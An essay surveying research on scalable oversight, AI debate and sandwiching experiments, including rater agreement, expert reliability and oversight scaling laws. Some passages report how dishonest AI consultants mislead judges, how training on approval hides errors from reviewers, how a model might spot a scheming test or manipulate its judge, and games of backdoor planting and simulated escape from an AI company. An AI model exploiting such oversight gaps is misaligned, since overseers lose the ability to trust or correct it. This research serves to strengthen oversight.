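Researchers usually report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two experts each say yes to 90 of 100 questions and agree on 86, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

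As the example shows, kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if one answer is much more common than the other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers four text-labeling studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raters agreed on more than 85% of items in each, but a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.45. In *ragR* (2026), two annotators disagreed on only one of 30 items but had a kappa of 0, because one of them had given every item the same label. Raw agreement is therefore worth checking alongside kappa.

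Sometimes raw agreement and kappa are both low. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had AI systems and simpler methods generate astronomy questions from papers published before a cutoff date. Raters then read the abstracts of later papers and decided whether astronomers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it. Two human raters labeled the same 90 questions, agreed on fewer than half, and had a kappa of 0.17. One rater was a non-expert who had developed one of the systems under test, and the other was a professional annotation team, so the result doesn't show how often two astronomers would disagree. Mao concludes that the categories were too loosely defined for careful readers to converge on them, which would mean that an AI judge had no settled human answer to match.

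The AI models in Mao's study agreed with one another much more than the people did. Two frontier models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had only 0.21 with the professional team. The highest agreement, 0.71, was between the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They used the label "answered" two and four times in 90 questions, while GPT-4.1 used it 25 times. Mao suggests that their agreement reflects a shared cautious default more than a shared judgment. A panel of human experts with cautious professional habits could agree closely for the same reason.

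### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports a simulation in which a model agreed with two simulated raters more than they agreed with each other, which many researchers have assumed can't happen with human raters. Each item had a number, and a higher number made a rater more likely to say yes, but every answer also involved a good deal of chance. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of these labels, half from each rater, and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average kappa with the raters was about 0.35, while the raters' kappa with each other was 0.16. The raters' random errors largely canceled out in training, and the model applied the underlying rule consistently.

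Elangovan and colleagues reply that when experts barely agree, a model may beat them on 100 items by luck. That is a fair warning about any single dataset, but luck does not explain an average over 100 simulations. In their chest X-ray study, the disputed cases also gave a misleading ranking of the models. The older Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on those cases alone, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous ones.

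A result similar to Richie and colleagues' also occurs with real raters. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images, and an AI judge agreed with their majority answer with a kappa of 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. As with Deng and colleagues' scientific figures, the judge may only have been good at predicting the typical rater.

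Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes a much older study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each patient already had a separate diagnosis, which served as an independent standard. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and used it to predict diagnoses for new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

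So a system can learn entirely from an expert and still outperform that expert. This qualifies the circularity objection, because a debate could in principle beat a panel by reasoning as its members do with fewer random errors. But a formula that imitates a clinician keeps the clinician's consistent mistakes, such as giving too much weight to one part of the test. Imitating a panel would likewise keep the mistakes its members share.

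Pooling many people's labels has the same limitation. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers commonly treat pooled labels as the truth, although pooling mainly reduces random variation and nobody knows how far the result is from the truth. While arguing over the story questions, Michael and colleagues' debaters found mistakes in answer keys that several careful readers had approved.

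### How experts have done at forecasting

Forecasts are a useful test of experts because they can eventually be checked against events. Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who worked on political and economic questions. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years' experience. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they did barely better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting, which they conclude is impossible because history depends on accidents nobody can foresee.

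Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls "foxes," were more accurate than "hedgehogs," who organized their thinking around one big idea. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the media prefer confident pundits with a powerful story, who are on average worse forecasters. If that is right, an experimenter who recruits a panel from the best-known names in a field may be choosing less accurate experts.

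Even so, Tetlock thinks political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. The British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's findings when he said that the country had had enough of experts. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that this was a "somewhat dangerous misreading."

More recent results are more favorable to experts, at least over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters," people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. On the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two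 simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. It also couldn't correct mistakes that most participants made in the same direction. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. The experts were closer on AI and the superforecasters were closer on carbon capture, so an experimenter who always trusted the same group would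 have used the less accurate forecast on one of the two questions.

### When to trust expert judgment

Kahneman, who had long documented errors in judgment, and Klein, who had long studied firefighters and other professionals who judge well under pressure, expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They propose two conditions for skilled judgment. The situation must contain reliable clues to what is going on or what will happen next, and people must have had enough practice, with fast and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus that expertise develops only under identifiable conditions such as these.

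A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse because such signs exist and the commander soon finds out whether a hunch was right. A stock trader has much less chance of learning to predict prices, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among astronomers, accountants, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

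Experience doesn't help much if the feedback is wrong. An early twentieth-century doctor had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid, and confirmed these hunches by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Each new case would have made him more confident and made him look more accurate to colleagues.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that such mixed skill is typical, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends. They also warn that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, since a hunch based on skill feels the same as one that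 isn't.

Anyone scoring debates therefore can't rely on a single accuracy figure for "economists" or "military strategists." A panel's record on next year's steel prices is some evidence of how well it forecasts other short-term prices, but little evidence of how well it can judge whether a trade war would be wise. It would be better to break a policy question into parts and estimate the panel's accuracy separately for each kind of part. Some parts, such as what a similar program cost elsewhere, will have answers that the panel or the experimenter can look up.

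### Strategic and moral questions

Strategic questions usually fail both conditions. A general or chief executive makes only a few very large decisions, learns the results years later, and never finds out how the alternative would have turned out. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback professionals get on their long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." A good short-term record may not show whose long-term judgments to trust, either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

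If a panel is only slightly better than chance, comparing debate with it is almost useless. Suppose the panel is right on 55% of yes/no strategic questions. A perfect debate would agree with it 55% of the time, and a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. With 100 questions, luck would often move either agreement rate by five points. Experimenters would need many hundreds of questions to tell a perfect debate from a coin toss with any confidence, and there may not be that many good strategic questions that a panel is willing to answer.

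Accuracy is harder to define for moral questions. Condorcet's theorem assumes a right answer that exists independently of the vote. If there is one, people may still miss it because they lack the relevant facts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of whether a particular injury was medical malpractice, which may depend on details of medicine and law that most people don't know. A panel can help avoid such mistakes, especially if its members know different things, and experimenters can check at least some of the facts.

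But Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing about some questions even after everyone has learned the facts and thought them through. Suppose a panel splits six to four on a tax policy because six members care most about liberty and four care most about equality. Adding a hundred more experts from the same profession would show more precisely how common each view is in that profession, but it would not make the majority more likely to be right about the tax.

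## Sandwiching experiments: experts as stand-in truth

An expert panel is a poor substitute for truth on questions that nobody can answer reliably, so sandwiching experiments draw on the many subjects in which experts clearly know more than other people. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group tries to supervise the model, and the stronger group assesses how well the weaker group did.

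### Cotra's proposal

The design comes from Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which begins with health advice. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, had learned from a great deal of medical text and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user might, and nobody could easily tell whether it was giving the best advice it could. A program learning to play Go doesn't have this problem, because it can learn from whether it wins or loses each game. Cotra calls tasks like health advice "fuzzy", meaning that no simple rule can score them.

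In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions by showing it good examples and giving feedback on its attempts. Then people who can't code try to get the same performance from the model. They might use other AI models to explain technical terms, split the problem among many people, or have models argue in front of them. If they match the engineers' results, their method has made up for the expertise they lack. In another example, people who speak only English, with at most a dictionary, supervise translation into French.

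Cotra keeps the engineers out of the second stage because the people who can't code are in the position everyone will be in once a model's work is beyond all engineers. A company that only wanted good code would let the engineers do all the supervising, but this experiment lets researchers practice for that situation while someone can still catch their mistakes.

The non-experts' goal, in Cotra's words, is to "reproduce the judgments of the more-capable set of humans." Sandwiching thus scores people by their agreement with experts, much as panel scoring does. This is easier to defend when the experimenter has good independent reason to think the experts are right, as with engineers who can run the code. But the best possible result is to match the experts. Cotra also sketched some tests for models that surpass every expert, but these need other kinds of evidence. The design also limits the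 choice of subject to those with reliable experts, since a panel that is right on only 55% of strategic questions is a weak standard to score against.

### How a full experiment would run

Bowman and colleagues turned Cotra's idea into a protocol with stricter rules. The non-experts may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have written. People trying to get good medical advice from a model, for example, couldn't ask a doctor or look in a medical textbook. They might instead ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same.

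The protocol has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to improve the model's behavior and check the results, until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts examine the model only after this, comparing it with one they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use what the experts found to revise the method, then repeat the inner loop. They stop when they can say whether any method of that type is good enough, and if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures could do.

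The researchers are looking for a method that works on the first attempt, without correction from the experts. If they find one for many different tasks and increasingly capable models, they will have some reason to use it where no expert can check the result.

Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision the model could receive. They assume that the experts have all the knowledge and skill the task requires and make an honest effort. If so, any difference between the experts and the non-experts is the non-experts' mistake. The assumption is reasonable for fluent speakers checking a simple translation. For a policy question, it would rule out the possibility that the experts are wrong, which is the basis of the circularity objection.

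The inner loop could also end too early. It stops when the non-experts are convinced, and a method might make them confident without making them accurate, an error that only the experts would notice.

### The first experiment

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment. Participants could chat with the model but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

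One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that Michael and colleagues later used for debate. Participants could see the story but had only five minutes to answer, and reading it would have taken 15 to 30 minutes. They answered 100 questions in each condition, with and without the model's help.

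| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

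People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best result, and much higher than people working alone. They did this partly by cross-examining the model. On the exam questions, some asked whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that the model's earlier replies could not influence the next one. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the text.

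No experts took part. The 90% in the last row is a guess by MMLU's creators at what a committee of experts would score. The 93.5% comes from earlier research in which people read the stories without a time limit.

An experiment that grades participants against an answer key instead of expert judgment can show that they surpassed the experts. Experts score an estimated 90% on MMLU, so participants with a good enough method could have scored 95%. But the exam questions have a key only because somebody had already worked out the answers. Using a key avoids the circularity by leaving out the fuzzy tasks that Cotra wanted to study.

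Bowman and colleagues also departed from the full design by showing participants the right answer after each question. Nobody supervising a model on unanswered questions would get such feedback. The feedback probably didn't affect the result much, since participants' accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Participants also answered all the assisted questions before the unassisted ones, so anything they learned would have made the model look less helpful.

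The researchers excluded two of the ten participants because they did better alone than the model did, one scoring 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories. The exclusions follow from the design, which requires participants weaker than the model. But excluding them also removed the two people the model was least likely to help, so the average benefit for an unselected group would probably be smaller.

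Participants were also too confident. The group's weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Without an answer key to reveal these errors, such a confident group might well have ended the inner loop and declared the model safe to rely on.

### Debates about a hidden text

Bowman and colleagues expected debate to suit sandwiching experiments because one debater has to argue for a wrong answer. Even a usually honest model will then try to mislead the judge, which makes the experiment a harder and more realistic test.

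Michael and colleagues describe their debates as a variant of sandwiching in which skilled human debaters stand in for a future AI system. The judges knew almost nothing at the start, and in 91% of the debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, yet the judges chose the official answer 84% of the time.

The debaters found some of the official answers arguable or wrong, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even someone who knew the story perfectly would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time.

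The researchers told the judges to choose the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so when a question was ambiguous, the debaters could argue about what its author probably had in mind. That is sensible when an answer key decides who wins, but it also shows how debaters can adapt to the people who score them. If a panel's opinion were the answer key for a strategic question, the same instruction would reward debaters for arguing about what the panel was likely to say.

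An answer key does let researchers find out why a method fails. Michael and colleagues checked the judges' mistakes against the stories. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater failed to make good use of important evidence. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get important evidence out of a dishonest adviser. The researchers infer that more skillful arguers would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. They couldn't have done this analysis on an open policy question, because they wouldn't have known which verdicts were mistaken.

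Khan and colleagues tested the same prediction with AI debaters and did not use the answer key until the end. They selected arguments by how persuasive another AI model found them, which requires no right answers. They chose human judges by how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

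The human judges' 88% was close to the 89% that people had scored on similar questions with the story in front of them, although Khan and colleagues expected readers to score higher on the clearer questions selected for the study. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy, 48% with no help and 92.5% with the full story.

### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in the story experiments lacked information rather than ability. Khan and colleagues describe their AI judges as otherwise as capable as the debaters, and giving a judge the story would have closed most of the gap. But someone supervising a superhuman strategist might have every relevant document and still not understand why one plan was better than another. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only a "limited notion of expertise gap" and that we may not learn much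 from it about differences in reasoning.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* separates the two kinds of gap. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, used nine sets of questions with answer keys. In some sets, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer to a question such as whether the cystic duct is the same as the bile duct. In others, the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in a problem about how many hours someone who reads eight pages in 20 minutes would take to read 120 pages. The debaters could have an advantage on these problems only by being better at solving them or by knowing more to begin with.

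When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate made every AI judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than it was alone. But every judge did better when it read the article itself than when it relied on the debate.

When judges and debaters had the same written information, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the model used for the debaters, so as a judge it was no weaker than they were.

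These experiments are therefore better evidence that debate can pass on information than that it can make up for missing skill. One possible reason is that a judge can check a quotation against the text but may be unable to check reasoning that is too hard to follow. The researchers suggest another, which is that the judges had probably had much more training in answering questions than in judging debates, so training them as judges might help.

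One result was more encouraging for debate. In some tests, the researchers looked only at cases where an AI model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When that answer was wrong and the model had no opponent, the judge usually accepted the answer. With an opponent, the judge was much better at spotting wrong answers, though slightly more likely to reject right ones.

The exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment also mainly tested a gap in knowledge. The model knew more than the participants, but they were often better at drawing conclusions from the facts. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Current models reason far better, so participants in a repeat of the experiment would struggle to make the same contribution.

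### Contested claims about COVID-19

The judges in the story experiments had no opinions to overcome. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who did. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical of those views. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. They answered once, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant over three rounds, and then answered again.

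Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views benefited most from hearing two sides. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Skeptical judges became more accurate with both methods, reaching 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, but the difference between the methods could easily be due to chance.

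The correct answers came from an existing set of claims that experts had checked against scientific journal articles. This answer key records what experts took the published research to show, so using it is closer to using a panel than using a hidden story is. The key is probably a good guide to the truth for a claim about masks and germs. But Rahman and colleagues also gave the AI systems reference sources to cite. If the published research was wrong on some point, the key and the debaters' sources could easily share the error.

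The experiment therefore shows that debate can bring people with strong opinions closer to the scientific consensus. This is useful to know because debate could have hardened their opinions instead. But the experiment can't show whether debate would help people notice that a consensus was wrong.

### Unfamiliar science

The judges had weaker opinions in an October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues on little-known science and technology. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, including debate, consultancy and group discussion. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a nuclear-fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction.

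Accuracy stayed roughly the same with consultancy, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but rose by about 16 points with debate, to 57.6%. Comparing these changes probably overstates debate's advantage, because the people who read debates started ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate.

Carro and colleagues took true statements from sources they considered reliable, such as NASA, and wrote a plausible false version of each. No subject experts checked either set. Most of the statements seem uncontroversial, but the researchers counted it as true that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, and used that statement to sort participants by their general beliefs. An expert might reasonably dispute it, depending on what counts as an organ.

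A few wrong labels would not account for all of the improvement. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong, and on those questions debate moved every judge from the correct answer to the labeled one. Five of the 16 points gained would then be losses, and the other 11 would still be gains, leaving a true improvement of about six points.

The researchers also regrouped the individual judgments to see how small panels of judges would have voted. After debate, a simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time. A vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate, and this was the highest accuracy that human judges reached in the study. But individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so pooling their answers added only a few points. Letting people discuss the question and then answer again added nothing.

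Carro and colleagues' judges lacked specialized knowledge, which is closer to a real gap in expertise than not having read a story. But the questions were simple. Someone who knew the history of the Joint European Torus could answer without difficult reasoning, and Carro and colleagues say this limits what we can learn from the results about harder tasks.

### AI models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the human judge with a weak AI model and the experts with an answer key. The Google DeepMind study used about five million responses from AI models, which would be impractical to collect from people. The substitution is useful for testing many versions of a method quickly, as long as AI judges respond to debate as people do.

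Carro and colleagues' results suggest that debate often doesn't help AI judges. They gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debates gave them less new information.

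To make the AI judges more like uninformed people, Carro and colleagues told some of them to hold a false general belief about the subject. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after. This result is hard to interpret because Carro and colleagues told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons, and they concede that these instructions may have conflicted.

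Rahman and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar method. AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges with no assigned character. Debate can therefore look better or worse with AI judges than with human ones. A method that does well with AI judges still needs to be tested with human judges if people are going to use it.

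### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can choose the right answer because of a bad argument, and an ordinary answer key won't reveal this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed key for a collection of long solutions to problems in subjects including medicine, mathematics, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Some solutions are correct and others contain mistakes, many of which experts have located or described. An experimenter can use these annotations to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the real mistake.

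A judge can recognize that a solution is wrong without being able to identify the error. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying what was wrong with the flawed ones. If a debate persuades a judge to reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, the correct verdict is weaker evidence that the judge will get the next question right.

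Recchia and colleagues also found that it is getting harder to find experts who outperform the model. On a set of medical questions, the best AI model had an F1 score of 0.94 for telling correct solutions from flawed ones, and a single clinician had 0.55. The model described the mistake in 80% of the flawed solutions and the clinician in 34%. The reference labels came from several clinicians, so a group might have done better than one person. But an experimenter who used one clinician as the expert for this task would have chosen someone less accurate than the model. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and there are probably fewer tasks suitable for sandwiching today's strongest models.

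Experts can also disagree about what a mistake is. One programming test used arguments that reached the right conclusion about a piece of code but gave the wrong reason. The best model's explanation of the flaw matched the expert reference explanation 40% of the time, and human programmers' matched it 26% of the time. Subtle flaws are hard to find, but Recchia and colleagues think the task may also be ambiguous. When experts match the reference explanation so rarely, it is hard to treat every departure from it as an error.

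This limits how far sandwiching can support the use of debate on open questions. The experiments show that people who know less than the debaters can move toward an answer that somebody else already knows, and that hearing two sides often helps them more than hearing one. They haven't shown that people can get beyond what that person knows.

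## Whether success below expert level carries over above it

A supporter of sandwiching can accept all this and reply that the experiments test a method of supervision, and that the answers matter only as evidence of whether it works. A carpenter who has checked a tape measure against several boards of known length will trust it on a board that nobody has measured. If people who know little medicine can use a method to get expert-quality advice from a model, and the method also works for law and programming, it may work on a model that knows more medicine than any doctor.

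### The inductive argument

In an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra argues that success below expert level can carry over above it under two conditions. The experimenters must keep the experts' knowledge out of the tools and procedures that help the non-experts, and the methods must work in several fields and for people at several skill levels. If both conditions hold, Cotra sees "no particular reason to believe they would not continue working" when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This is Cotra's starting assumption, and Cotra is very unsure what supervision would look like at that point.

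The argument looks strongest from the non-expert's point of view. Someone who can't read code can't tell whether a program comes from a model slightly below the best engineer or slightly above. Either way, they ask the same questions, hear the same kinds of objection and check the same small facts. Researchers need the best engineer to grade the result, but the method itself doesn't use that engineer's skill. If the method has worked for people with no training, some training and a lot of training, each time with a model more skilled than they were, it would be a strange coincidence if it failed exactly at the level where no human could grade the result.

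This is a good partial answer to the circularity objection, because the experimenter relies on experts only for questions where there is independent reason to trust them, and never asks a panel to certify answers to open questions.

How capable a model the method could supervise depends on why it works. Suppose laypeople are at 20 on a scale of skill, the best experts are at 60, and laypeople can supervise a model at 55. Cotra claims that laypeople could probably also supervise a model at 61 or 62, which requires only that success doesn't drop suddenly. Expecting the method to work on far more capable models requires the bolder assumption that success depends on the gap between judge and model, not on their absolute level. If that is true, then because laypeople can manage a gap of 35 points, experts using the same method could supervise a model at 95.

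Even the modest version is open to doubt. Language models learn so much from what experts have written that expert level is a special point for them. Bowman and colleagues' rules stop participants from opening a medical textbook, but the model they question learned from many. When it explains to a layperson why a dose is too high, it can draw on explanations that doctors wrote for students. No such explanations exist for what even the best doctors don't know. A model that gained its skill beyond expert level by trial and error might be right but have no explanation that a layperson could follow.

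The induction also has to extend to a different kind of question, because sandwiching works only in fields with reliable experts. Success in ten such fields does not establish success in a field without them. A reader's review beneath Cotra's post makes a related point about ethics, noting that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice but agree much less on how to judge whether an AI system is doing good.

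### Experts still choose the method

Keeping the experts' knowledge out of the method is harder than it sounds. In Bowman and colleagues' outer loop, researchers revise the method after seeing what the experts found, then try again. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) follows the same design. It treats expert supervision as an approximate upper bound and scores a method by how well the experts think the model's output matches the intended result. Even if no expert helped with the supervision, researchers who keep whichever method scores best are selecting for agreement with experts, just as developers do when they tune a debate protocol to a panel.

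Picking the best of 16 methods this way lets in at most four bits of expert knowledge (log₂ 16 = 4), equivalent to four yes/no answers. That is far too little to store a panel's opinions on a hundred questions, but it is enough to pick out a general leaning. For example, one of the methods might tell judges to favor whichever debater cites the mainstream view. That would raise the score in every field where the mainstream is right, but make judgments worse on exactly the questions where people hope debate will improve on the experts. Researchers can usefully choose the method in some fields and then test it once in others, but a bias toward the mainstream would pass that test too.

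### Why the errors may be different

Bowkis and colleagues give more specific reasons to expect trouble above expert level. They consider a plan to have AI agents take over research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Much of this research consists of tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues think the agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone.

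One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training eliminates nine-tenths of the noticeable ones and none of the others. The model now makes 28 errors, but reviewers would miss 20 of them, or 71%, compared with 20% before. In a sandwiching experiment, experts who know more than the reviewers can find those 20, but nobody can if the reviewers are already the best experts available.

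Cotra describes an early case of too much optimization, from a 2020 study that trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers built a statistical model of human ratings and trained the summarizer to score well on it. When they optimized too hard for that score, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive. They solved the problem by penalizing summaries that strayed too far from what people had written. This fix is sensible for a model below human level but would be awkward for one above it, because it keeps the output close to human work.

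Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. An agent might design a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name. This is a real difficulty, but models well below the best experts make strange mistakes too, and a sandwiching experiment can measure how often non-experts catch them.

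A more worrying possibility is that some correct solutions will rest on arguments no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such arguments might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that a model has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. A defender of the inductive argument can reply that laypeople are already in this position with experts. Most people can't follow a proof in advanced mathematics, and if debate helps them judge one anyway, it has worked for an argument they couldn't follow. But human experts developed their concepts to teach them to other humans, and a patient layperson could learn them in a few years. It is unclear whether the same will be true of a superhuman model's concepts, and no experiment in which human experts are the most capable participants can settle this.

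Even ordinary expertise is hard to supervise. One early reply to Cotra's proposal compared it to a business owner working with a lawyer on a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. Businesses have had this problem for centuries, yet an owner who also knows contract law will usually get a better contract. If that is right, the inductive argument may fail at an earlier step, because there may be no general method for bringing non-experts up to expert level.

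Other critics asked which conditions in an experiment would also have to hold outside it. The model in the experiment may not understand human psychology well enough to manipulate its judge. The researchers may have put only mild pressure on the model to win the judge's approval. And the model may face the same sort of problems in use as in testing, which would no longer be true if it could change its surroundings. A stronger model could break all of these conditions at once without the gap between judge and model looking any larger.

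Many important judgments also depend on combining several pieces of evidence, which sandwiching experiments seldom test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Debate usually narrows a dispute to one point that a judge can check, and in this case every individual point might pass the check even though the overall conclusion was wildly overconfident.

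Even so, Bowkis and colleagues recommend further sandwiching experiments, along with tests on completed research that a model has not seen. They regard tasks that experts can grade as a useful stand-in while researchers develop better methods. That seems right, since a method that fails on questions experts can answer is unlikely to succeed on questions they can't.

### Oversight as the gap widens

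Researchers can measure some of this by using AI models for both sides. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which one player tries to defeat oversight and the other, the overseer, tries to prevent it. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge and wins by picking the right answer. In another, the overseer looks for a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the other player planted in a computer program. The other two games are Mafia, in which players try to identify a liar among them, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

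Engels and colleagues gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as chess federations do for players. If the overseer's rating is *E*_G and the opponent's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

which is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the overseer is 400 points behind. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Over a middle range, skill at a game rises roughly in a straight line with general ability. Below that range a model is too weak to play properly, and above it extra ability stops helping.

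These straight lines make it possible to state the gap assumption exactly. Let *g* be the overseer's general rating and Δ the opponent's lead over it. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds *m*_G points to a model's skill as overseer and *m*_H points to its skill as opponent. The overseer's advantage in the game is then

*c* + (*m*_G − *m*_H)*g* − *m*_HΔ

where *c* is a constant for each game. The absolute level *g* drops out only if *m*_G and *m*_H are equal. If *m*_G is 1 and *m*_H is 2, and the two players start out evenly matched, adding 200 points to the general rating of both leaves the gap unchanged but cuts the overseer's chance of winning from 50% to 24%.

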